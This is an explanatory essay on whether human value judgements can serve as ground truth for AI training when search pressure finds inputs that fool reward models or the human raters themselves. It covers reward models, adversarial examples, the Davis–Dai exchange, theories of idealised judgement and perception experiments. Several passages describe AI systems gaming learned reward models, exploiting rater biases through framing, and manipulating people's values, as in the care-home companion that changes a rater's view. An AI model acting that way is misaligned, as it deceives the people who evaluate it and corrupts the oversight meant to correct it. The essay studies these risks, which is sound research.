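# Can human value judgements serve as ground truth if people have adversarial examples?

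## Human labels, adversarial examples and the question they raise

A human label is a person's rating or classification of an input, which developers use to train or check a machine-learning model. The person who gives the label is the rater. In training, the label serves as ground truth, the answer that counts as correct by definition. The training procedure counts any difference between the model's output and the label as the model's error, and it has no separate standard for detecting when the label is wrong.

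With photographs of birds this rarely matters, because an ornithologist can settle the doubtful cases. AI developers also rely on human labels for questions that no such expert can settle. They ask people which of two answers is more helpful, or whether a plan looks acceptable, and train systems to produce what people rate highly. Many proposals for aligning AI (getting AI systems to do what people want of them) treat a person's judgement of a situation or an action as the correct answer about its value. People judge the situations they ordinarily meet tolerably well, but it is much less clear how well they would judge situations that a powerful search had selected or constructed for their high scores.

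### From ratings to a search for high scores

Raters tend to be steadier when they compare two things than when they give marks, so developers usually collect comparisons. A rater sees a request *x* and two candidate answers, *a* and *b*, and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an output. The network gives each answer a number *r*, and the usual recipe turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

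$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that about 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Random disagreement among raters shrinks the gap between scores but does little other harm. But if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and a better fit reproduces that preference more exactly.

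The simplest way for developers to use the score is selection, where a language model writes several answers and a program keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system's parameters over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. A planning system could use the score to compare actions before it takes one. These procedures differ mainly in their optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process selects for inputs that score highly. A long training run applies much more optimisation pressure than picking the best of four answers.

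Rare errors in a reward model matter more when a search selects for high scores. Suppose the model badly overrates one answer in 100,000. Someone who checks a thousand random answers will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A search through ten million answers will come across about a hundred overrated ones, and if these outscore every correctly rated answer, the search will return one of them. High average accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model has correctly rated the winner of a large search.

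A reward model can overrate an answer for two reasons. It may have mispredicted the raters' judgement, in which case new labels will expose the error and help correct it. Or it may have predicted their judgement perfectly but the raters are wrong, and then more labels of the same kind will confirm the error.

### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers are the best-studied case of a search finding rare errors. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has selected or built so that a classifier or a person gives a wrong answer. In the most familiar one, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the change, but the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial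 Examples* (2017).

In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. To attack it, they changed every pixel by the same small amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that each change pushed the total towards the wrong answer. With *n* pixels and an average weight of size *m*, the total shifts by ε*mn*, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. At ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

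Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its pushes on the total mostly cancel, so the attacker has to choose the direction. A classifier can therefore be accurate on ordinary digits and fairly reliable on noisy ones, yet fail on nearly all digits altered by someone who can see its weights. For neural networks, which are more complicated than a weighted sum, the attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the error fastest, and changes the pixels in that direction. Reward models are neural networks too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all contemporary machine-learning systems are vulnerable to such attacks and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

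A formal definition of an adversarial example needs a correct label to compare with the classifier's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a "labelling oracle", 𝒪, a function that gives every input its true label or marks it as having none. An adversarial example for a classifier *f* is any input *x*\* that someone has created such that *f*(*x*\*) ≠ 𝒪(*x*\*). In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues showed altered images to several raters and accepted a label when at least about 70% of them agreed on it. This is reasonable for digits, but it makes human judgement the standard for error, so under a definition of this form no input can fool the people.

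### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train a model on the worst inputs an attacker can find within a stated set, each with its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

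In the formula, *x* is an image from the data 𝒟, *y* is its label, θ stands for the network's parameters and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker picks a change δ from the set *S* of allowed changes to make *L* as large as possible. The developer then picks θ to make that worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. *S* is usually the set of all changes within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget lets each pixel change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The attacker's problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so developers approximate one by taking a series of small gradient steps and bringing the image back within the budget after each step. A classifier trained this way is called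 a robustified network.

Mądry and colleagues valued the formula because it makes a guarantee possible. If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no attack within *S* can succeed. Developers have to specify *S* first, and the guarantee covers only the changes in *S*.

The label *y* stays the same while the attacker alters the image, and nobody asks a person what the altered image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they compared adversarial training to a model requesting labels on new points, except that the human is replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The copied label is correct only if no change in *S* alters what the image shows.

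Small changes to an image can change its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits, by hand and by an automated method, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 of the brightness range. People changed their classification of 88% of the hand-altered digits and 37% of the automatically altered ones. The researchers then tested a network that would provably keep its correct original answer for 87% of the test digits under any change of that size. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones, because it kept original labels that no longer fitted the altered pictures.

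Tramèr and colleagues proved that a better measure of distance offers no shortcut. A distance measure is aligned if every input with the same true label as *x* lies closer to *x* than any input with a different label. Anyone who had an aligned measure could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example, so building one is as hard as solving the original classification task.

### The case that robust classifiers are attainable

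Zack M. Davis's essay "Ironing Out the Squiggles" (2024) applies this research to alignment. The word "squiggles" comes from a 2018 exchange between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had predicted that functions learned by gradient descent would keep odd faults at their edges that a powerful intelligence could find and no realistic amount of extra computing would remove. Christiano thought it more likely that classifying all slightly altered images correctly simply takes a bigger model and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would work.

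Davis disclaimed expertise but thought the later evidence leaned towards Christiano. Mądry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that had been made robust to adversarial examples. When the attacker was allowed large enough changes, the successful ones looked meaningful instead of like noise. For example, the attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv and two co-workers had found that images built to mislead robust networks also changed what people reported seeing. Davis took both results as signs that these networks had come to draw their boundaries roughly where people do, and that adversarial examples might be a fixable consequence of high-dimensional geometry and of useful but fragile features in the data.

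The same essay warns that a function for judging whether an action looks good is not safe for driving an enormous search over unnatural inputs, even if it is right almost all the time on natural ones. For Davis, this is why robustness matters so much to alignment. Developers can hope to optimise hard for a learned standard if they can make it robust, but otherwise the standard will fail under the search.

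Progress against attacks within the perturbation budget looks slow. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of attacked images correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 75.28% for the most robust network in a public catalogue, under a different, standardised set of attacks. Robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where that network gets 93.6% right and the best ordinary one gets 99.5%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robustness on this task would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

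Measured human performance was only about 90%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had beaten the best network, and the group classed 727 of them as invalid because the attack had blurred the object away or turned it into something else. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the 90% figure rests on the assumption that people would have correctly classified every image the network did. Still, part of the gap that Yudkowsky's side might point to seems to come from bad labels in the test, which helps Davis's case.

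Robustified networks agree less with people on images outside the budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures that two robustified networks confidently put in different categories. They made 1,008 of these from four networks, and 60 people chose between the two categories. Each network matched the human choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority vote of the other raters predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The average of 50% is partly built in, because the two networks behind each picture always disagree and one has to be wrong. But one network could still have come out ahead, and none did. Another 17 robustified networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed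 with one another 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, the networks that scored better against attacks were no closer to people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a network only near natural images and gives no direct guidance on where boundaries should lie farther away. This matters when a search is free to move away from natural images.

### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on alignment for many years, replied in the comments under Davis's essay. Dai disputed the optimism about images, suspecting that adversarial training was teaching networks to discount particular features and so treating symptoms. Dai's other argument concerns the assumptions behind adversarial training, and would hold even if Davis were right about images. Set out as premises, it runs as follows.

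1. A learned rating function that is right on nearly all natural inputs is unsafe as the target of a powerful search, because the search will reach inputs on which the function is wrong.
2. Adversarial training protects only against attacks that developers specify in advance, and when the "attacker" is a very capable system optimising the world, they may have to allow it anything.
3. Adversarial training also needs a correct label for every attacked input, and for the question "how good is this situation?" no rule carries a label across from a known case to a nearby one.
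4. Developers would therefore have to ask people about arbitrary situations, which is slow and costly because present methods need so many labels.
5. People may have adversarial examples in their own value judgements, in which case some of the answers would be wrong.

If all five hold, human labels and adversarial training do not produce a rating function that is safe to optimise without limit. Dai suggested looking beyond adversarial training and trying to understand philosophical reasoning.

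The first premise, which Dai adopts from Davis, is a matter of degree. Choosing the best of a few ordinary answers hardly goes beyond natural examples, and the argument gives no reason to avoid it.

On the second premise, even image researchers' lists of attacks have proved incomplete. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that simple rotations and shifts fool leading classifiers, and that changing hue and saturation can push a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. These changes aren't small by the usual pixel-by-pixel measure, but they wouldn't confuse a person. A system that acts in the world can make far more kinds of changes. A developer could instead restrict what the system may search over, which would give *S* a boundary again but exclude any good options outside it.

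The third premise rests on a real difference between images and values. If every pixel in a photograph of a horse is changed slightly, the result is nearly always still a photograph of a horse. But changing one sentence in a description of a medical trial, so that the patients never consented, barely alters the text and greatly alters the value of what it describes. Two descriptions with no sentence in common may also describe equally good outcomes. A theorem by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that a better distance measure would be hard to find, because one that kept good situations close together and away from bad ones would already contain the labels people were supposed to provide. The premise is too strong without qualification, though, since some changes plainly preserve value, such as rewording a description faithfully or listing the same facts in another order. Developers can copy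 labels across those changes, but this covers only a small region around each known case. It doesn't help with situations unlike anything in the data, which a strong search tends to find.

Losing the copying rule also creates a problem that the formula doesn't show. The attacker's half of the problem uses *y* at every step to find the change that increases the loss most. If *y* can change between steps, someone has to supply it at each one. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 500 million images, and asking a person about each image just once, at ten seconds a label, would take more than 750 working years. This labelling burden is premise 4. It partly reflects current techniques, so methods that learn from fewer labels would weaken the premise.

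Without premise 5, the argument shows only that human labels would be very expensive, and a rich enough developer might pay for them. Premise 5 adds that paying may not help. The situations that most need a label are those that a model of human raters scores very highly, and if the model inherited its fault from the raters, they will approve of those situations too. Dai suggested this premise as a possibility and cited Gaziv and co-workers as some evidence for it. Their evidence concerns what people see in pictures, and a photograph of a dog remains a photograph of a dog whatever viewers report. A judgement that a situation is good has no such original to be checked against. If the human label is ground truth by definition, premise 5 has no content until somebody says what a value judgement could be wrong about.

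## What it would mean for a person's value judgement to be wrong

Dai had raised the idea of adversarial examples in human values well before the exchange with Davis. In 2018 Dai described two ways AI could corrupt what people value. One was by accident, through systems that try to help. Such a system might give people power or novelty faster than their moral thinking could adapt, offer them options that some part of their motivation can't resist, or supply moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. While trying to find out what someone most wants, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values.

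People could also deliberately use AI systems to shift other people's values in their own favour. Dai thought this would be easier to do than to defend against, because attackers can check whether a target has adopted the intended value, which gives a training process a clear score to raise. Defenders have to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to score that distinction. People who expect to learn more about morality are also more exposed, because people who consider their values settled can block every message that might change their minds.

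One commenter asked what it could mean for a value judgement to be wrong. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people or with the facts, but a value system can't disagree with itself. The commenter suggested that the value system is the ground truth for alignment. If there is an objective morality, human values could fail to match it, but then developers should align their systems with that morality instead of anybody's values.

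Dai had no formal answer, but thought intuitively that a person's value function makes sense only in a small region of possible situations and behaves more or less at random outside it. It would be odd, Dai thought, to call the random part the person's real values and maximise it. The commenter replied that every basic value is arbitrary, since nothing further justifies it. Dai thought some were more arbitrary than others. To Dai, a value learned in childhood about familiar situations seemed less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and a random extrapolation seemed more like the second kind.

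The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai partly accepted this. People apply their values to mental models of the world, and if a situation is too strange to model, they may be unable to evaluate it at all. Indifference would be a fairly safe way to fail, because a search gains nothing from it. But a rater who has to pick one of two answers can't express indifference, and may choose based on something superficial.

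Paul Christiano, in the same discussion, accepted that on some inputs people behave badly "from the perspective of our endorsed idealizations", that is, by the standards of the wiser judges they would like to be. Christiano saw less value in the comparison with attacks on classifiers, since the possible remedies differ so much. The comparison led Dai to think the errors were more common. Dai had pictured them as bugs in rare cases, but came to picture a small, ill-defined region of sensible judgement surrounded by bad judgement.

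Another commenter argued that either people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values were never fooled. This argument leaves out time, because a person may approve of something on Monday and see the mistake a week later, after a system has already learned from Monday's rating.

### Five ways for a rating to fail

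Write *H*(*x*, *s*) for the rating that a person in state *s* gives to situation *x*. The state includes the person's beliefs, mood and values, and whatever they have just read. Write *H*\*(*x*) for the rating that *x* ought to get. The error is then

$$E(x,s) = H(x,s) - H^*(x)$$

The commenter's objection implies that *H*\* is just *H*, but *H* depends on the judge's state. If somebody rates the same plan 8 in the morning and 5 in the evening, a single correct rating can't equal both. A defender of the objection could say that the plan's value changes during the day, which is consistent but gives the developer no single label for the plan. Otherwise, the defender has to say which state counts, and ratings made in other states can then be wrong.

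A natural standard is the person's considered judgement, the one they would reach with more time, information and reflection, and without manipulation. If *s*\* is the state they would then be in, *H*\*(*x*) = *H*(*x*, *s*\*).

Suppose a care home with forty residents plans to replace its night staff with an AI companion that watches the residents and talks to them when they wake. A rater scores the plan from 0 to 10. Assume for now that the correct score is 4.

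A judgement can be wrong because of *random noise*, as when the rater gives the plan 5 on one day and 3 on another for no reason connected with the plan. If ratings scatter around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 25 independent ratings will typically be off by about 0.3. Adding more raters reduces this error further.

A value judgement can be wrong because the rater has a false belief about the facts. The rater gives the plan a 7 because she assumes that a nurse sleeps in the building, when the nearest nurse is half an hour away. Nothing is wrong with her values, but she has misunderstood the plan she is applying them to. Telling her about the nurse should fix the rating, but adding more raters won't if the document misleads them all.

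*Biased weighing of known facts.* Now the rater knows where the nurse is. She also knows that the home expects three residents a year, up from one, to fall and lie undiscovered until morning. But the plan opens with a moving story about a man who is no longer lonely at night, and the story sways her more than she would think right if she noticed its effect. She gives a 6. With a shared bias *b*, a standard deviation σ and *n* independent raters, the expected squared error of the average rating is

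$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *b* is 2 and σ is 1.5, so the expected squared error is 4.09 with 25 raters and almost exactly 4 with a million. The remaining error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on a describable class of inputs (plans that open with a touching story), so averaging over raters does not remove it. It is also the failure that most resembles an adversarial example, because a search can exploit it by putting the story first.

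*A changed judge.* The rater spends three months talking to the companion every evening. She comes to believe that people overrate human company, and she gives the plan a 9. She has all the facts and weighs them as she now thinks they deserve. The companion may have taught her something or worn her down, and the move from 4 to 9 looks the same either way. (Long questioning by a labelling process could change a rater too.)

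*No standard.* Suppose the planners revise their proposal so that the companion links the residents' brains and merges their memories until nobody can say how many people live in the home. Loneliness and consent are ideas about separate people, so the rater may not know how to apply them here, but she has to give a number and enters 10. If no amount of reflection would settle the question, *H*\*(*x*) does not exist for this plan and her rating can't be an error, though a search will still treat it like any other 10.

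### Judges with full information

Philosophers have long tried to say what *H*\* could be for someone who does not believe in moral facts independent of all minds. Ben-Moshe recounts in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to apply a moral term to something is to say how any ideal observer would react to it. A summary from EPFL lists the observer's traits: knowledge of all nonmoral facts, unlimited powers of perception, disinterest, dispassion, consistency and an otherwise normal mind. The observer's knowledge must be limited to nonmoral facts because an observer who already knew the moral facts would make the definition circular.

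Firth accepted that his ideal observer would be a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that people couldn't find out how such a being would react, and that it is unclear why its reactions should bind them. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people imagine by drawing on their experience of judging one another. An early version of the spectator corrects for misinformation and self-interest but may keep the prejudices of its society. In a slaveholding society, it might weigh slaveholders' interests fairly but ignore everyone else's. A universal spectator considers everyone the action affects. This standard is easier to reach than Firth's, but it starts from people's actual dealings with one another, so a society that AI had already reshaped might construct a different spectator.

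Other theories idealise the particular person whose good is in question. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In Velleman's (1988) account, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant information, drawn from current science, public evidence and logic. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge and faultless reasoning about means. The result is A+. What counts is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual circumstances, because A+ might have quite different needs. (A+ has no use for more information, for example, though A may need it badly.)

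Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Similarly, the informed version of the rater in the care home example would know about the distant nurse, so these theories deal easily with false beliefs.

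David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that people's responses make things good should idealise those people at all. The challenge resembles the one that the commenter put to Dai. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and that reason for charging it would disappear. Enoch concludes that the usual reason for idealising a judge assumes a truth that the judge is trying to track.

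Sobel answers that information gives the judge an accurate understanding of the option. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester may vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between them, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. The tester can do this without believing that one flavour is best regardless of what the person likes. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

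Sobel's reply seems to answer the commenter's objection in cases of false belief, since a person can easily be wrong about whether they favour a plan they have misunderstood. It helps less with biased weighing, because the rater who is moved by the lonely man's story already has the facts. To call her rating wrong, one has to show that it rests on something she would disown, such as the order of the pages, which would then be somewhat like the toothpaste.

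Full information may also be too much for one mind. Norlin (1995) describes two objections from Rosati (1995), who calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor". First, understanding all the options could take feelings that the person lacks, so the person may not care about what the Advisor cares about. Second, to appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, the Advisor would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left to base a preference on. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an Advisor impossible, and that a theory could instead require only as much information as the person can take in. This weaker requirement also suits rating better, since a developer could try to come close to meeting it.

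### Whether the route matters

The order in which a person learns things could change the values she ends up with. Suppose the care-home rater will spend a month of nights on the ward and read a clever essay arguing that residents' reports of their own feelings are worthless. If the nights come first, she will have heard the residents and will find the essay silly, but if the essay comes first, she will discount whatever they tell her. She has the same experiences either way, but she might rate the plan 3 in one case and 7 in the other.

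Railton saw this difficulty. In a footnote he suggests that one could extrapolate to A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. He calls that a big "if". In another footnote he admits that giving people the knowledge and powers of A+ may disturb the interests one hoped to measure. He takes this as a reason to be cautious in claiming what someone's interests are, but not to doubt that they have any.

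The standard can survive path dependence. A commenter under gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* compares the problem to the vagueness of "bald", a word that works well enough even though some heads are borderline. If some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Similarly, *H*\*(*x*) could be a range. If every reasonable route led to a rating between 3 and 5, a 9 would still be wrong. The standard fails only when the range covers most of the scale, which seems more likely for the merged residents than for the night staff.

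Manipulation is harder to deal with. The definition of a considered judgement explicitly excludes it, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation. One possible test is whether the same technique would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. This test would count hypnosis as manipulation, but also much of an ordinary upbringing, and it would miss an argument that misleads people only towards one conclusion. Requiring the judge to have full information offers little protection, since some true information might itself change the judge. Brandt's restriction to science, public evidence and logic excludes lies but still allows repetition and vividness, which manipulators also use.

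### Fitting judgements together

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium begins with the judgements people already make. Rawls used "considered judgements" in a narrower sense than the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes them as judgements people make when they have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly. For instance, the people judging should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have no personal stake in the answer. Another reference entry with the same title adds that people should drop judgements that change over time or in which they have little confidence. People then look for principles that account for the remaining judgements, and revise principles and judgements in turn until the two agree.

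This gives biased weighing a clear meaning. If the rater accepts the principle that a resident's safety does not depend on the order of the pages, her rating of 6 conflicts with it, and she has to give up one or the other. She will probably keep the principle. But the method doesn't always determine which to give up, so people who start from different judgements, or resolve their conflicts in a different order, may reach different conclusions.

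The filter does little to detect when the judge has been changed. After three months with the companion, the rater is calm, confident and well informed, has nothing to gain, and gives the same rating of 9 every week, so the judgement passes. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop the filter and assess doubtful judgements along with the rest during the process of adjustment. That could expose a manipulator who had altered one belief and left related beliefs alone, but it would do little against one who had altered many beliefs so that they fit together.

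Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted an AI system to carry out the extrapolation. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his request without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. Looking inside Fred's mind reveals that his real motive is hatred, which he thinks can never justify killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's "volition", because a Fred with less hatred would reject it with horror. The full proposal extends this to all of humanity. The system would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

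Yudkowsky also proposed three terms for how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. A wish that is distant or widely spread should lose its power to make things happen before it loses its power to prevent them. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

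Of the proposals here, this one deals most directly with path dependence and missing standards, because it treats disagreement among the extrapolated selves as a reason to hold back. It has more trouble with manipulation, because a false but irresistible argument would persuade every extrapolated self. The spread among them would then be small, and the system would treat their agreement as permission to act. As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky proposes that the extrapolation follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate them, so people could ask it to leave out bad influences. But someone a manipulator has already converted may wish to stay converted.

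### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold, in EPFL's summary, that moral statements refer to objective facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. On this view, a manipulator or the order in which somebody learned things can change *H* but not *H*\*. All of humanity could still be wrong even after reflecting for a thousand years.

Realism therefore answers the objection about ground truth most directly, and it seems to favour the commenter's advice to aim AI at morality itself. But developers cannot measure moral facts directly. They have people's judgements and arguments, and a search can find the faults in those whether or not moral facts exist. Dai suggested using philosophical reasoning to find out whether an objective morality exists and what it implies for alien situations, or whether there is some other right way to extend human values to them.

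Railton defends a version of realism in which facts about value are natural facts. Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists in facts about his body and circumstances, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, only reveal it. Railton argues that realists of this kind need facts that are independent of what people think but also affect what they think and do. Tad, a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie drinks milk and stays listless. Such experiences can bring people's wants closer to their interests.

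Because human judgement needs feedback, it should be weakest on things nobody has experienced. Care homes have long had night staff, and people know what happens when nobody comes, but nobody has lived with merged memories and had their opinion of them corrected by experience. Feedback can also mislead when the system being judged controls how people feel about the results, as a companion that cheers up neglected residents would.

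### What researchers can observe

Researchers can't measure *H*\* under any of these theories. But they can measure *H* for the same situation while varying the person's state and the description of the situation, and look for differences that no sensible *H*\* would allow.

Reframing gives the cleanest result. One group of raters reads that 37 of the 40 residents will get through the year without a fall that goes unnoticed overnight. Another reads that 3 of the 40 will fall and lie undiscovered until morning. If the average ratings are 7 and 4, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, at least one average is wrong by 1.5 points or more. This follows whatever the correct rating is, provided that it depends only on the facts and both descriptions convey them:

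$$\max\big(|H(x_1)-H^*|,\ |H(x_2)-H^*|\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,|H(x_1)-H(x_2)|$$

The test can't show which group is wrong, and it misses any bias that both descriptions share. Psychologists have measured many effects of wording and order.

Researchers can also test whether ratings hold up over time, by asking for one at once and another a month later, after the raters have read the whole plan and discussed it. A consistent fall from 6 to 4 suggests that the quick ratings missed something. A rating that stays the same is weaker evidence, because the changed rater's 9 would stay the same too. The researchers therefore also need raters who have never used the companion. If ratings of the merged residents keep changing with each new wording and each new month, that is some evidence that there is no *H*\* to find.

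Researchers can also tell the rater how the plan was selected and presented. Suppose they reveal that a program wrote ten million plans, kept the one it predicted raters would like most, and opened with the lonely man because such stories raise scores. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want a person to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to that person. Similarly, it seems fair to require that a rating not depend on withholding information from the rater. Some people will give a lower rating to anything a machine chose, however good it is, so the researchers also need a comparison plan that the program picked at random, and they need to disclose its origin too. If disclosure lowers the random plan's rating by one point and the selected plan's by three, dislike of machines could explain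 one of those three points. The other two probably reflect what raters think of how the program selected and presented the plan.

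## Evidence from vision: can small image changes mislead people?

Mistakes are easier to establish with photographs than with plans for a care home. If a viewer answers "dog" to a photograph of a cat, the experimenter can check the answer against a record of what was photographed. Experimenters can also state exactly how much they changed the picture. Dai's suggestion that people may have adversarial examples relies partly on such experiments, so the size of the changes and the viewers' task both matter.

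The standard way to attack a neural network uses the gradient of its answer with respect to every pixel, which researchers can't compute for a brain. Instead, they show people images designed to fool neural networks, hoping that the attack will transfer, as it often does from one network to another. If the attack fails, it's unclear whether human vision is robust or the network was a poor model of it.

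### Glimpses of about 70 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task hard so that small effects would show. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers had altered the pictures so that a set of ten networks would choose the other member of the pair. They changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People can see a change of that size, but given enough time they generally still recognise the original animal or vegetable.

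Any disturbance makes a picture harder to recognise, so extra mistakes alone would be weak evidence that the changes mislead people. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The inverted pattern was as strong as the original but no longer lined up with the image, and it changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the inverted one, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes.

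A second control removed the correct answer from the choices. Participants might see an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" with a slightly larger limit of 40 steps, and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, they chose the targeted category more than half the time. Damage to the picture can't explain this, because damage alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the inverted control. That figure comes from their Experiment 1, whose three groups are the same sizes as those in the 2018 experiment. The data are probably the same, so the result should not count as a replication.

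### When people can look as long as they like

Raters seldom have to answer after a fifteenth of a second. In their later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of one photograph, which stayed on the screen until they answered. The budgets were much smaller, from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Both versions came from the same photograph, so its real content couldn't decide the answer, and even a weak influence from the changes could show.

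In Experiment 2, with 389 participants, the researchers made two versions of each photograph. For a cat photograph, they altered one version to raise neural networks' confidence that it showed a cat, and the other to lower it. People picked the first as more cat-like 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But the attack might have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. Experiment 3, with 396 participants, therefore paired an image attacked towards a different category with one altered by the same pattern flipped left to right. People chose the attacked version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

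Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Another 389 participants compared images altered towards two different categories, which might be two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the category they were asked about, again leaning 5 to 7 points in the direction of the attack. A preference for the sharper or cleaner picture would have produced the same choice for both questions.

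At the smallest budget in Experiment 4, people followed the attack on 52% of trials, while a network not used to build the attack followed it on 85.3%. We can compare these figures crudely by assuming that, on each trial, a viewer either responds to the change or guesses with 50/50 odds. If a viewer responds on a fraction *q* of trials, they follow the attack with probability (1 + *q*)/2, which makes *q* about 4% for people and 71% for the network.

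People also made few mistakes when they had to name a single altered picture, even at the largest budget of 16. The changes could influence which of two nearly identical pictures people chose, but could rarely make them misidentify what a picture plainly showed.

This is less reassuring for ratings than it sounds, because developers usually ask raters to choose between two answers that may be about equally good. Adding raters would make the problem worse. If each rater independently had a 52% chance of choosing the attacked version, a majority of 2,500 raters would choose it about 98% of the time. The bias in the experiment varied from picture to picture, so this calculation only illustrates how voting amplifies a small systematic error.

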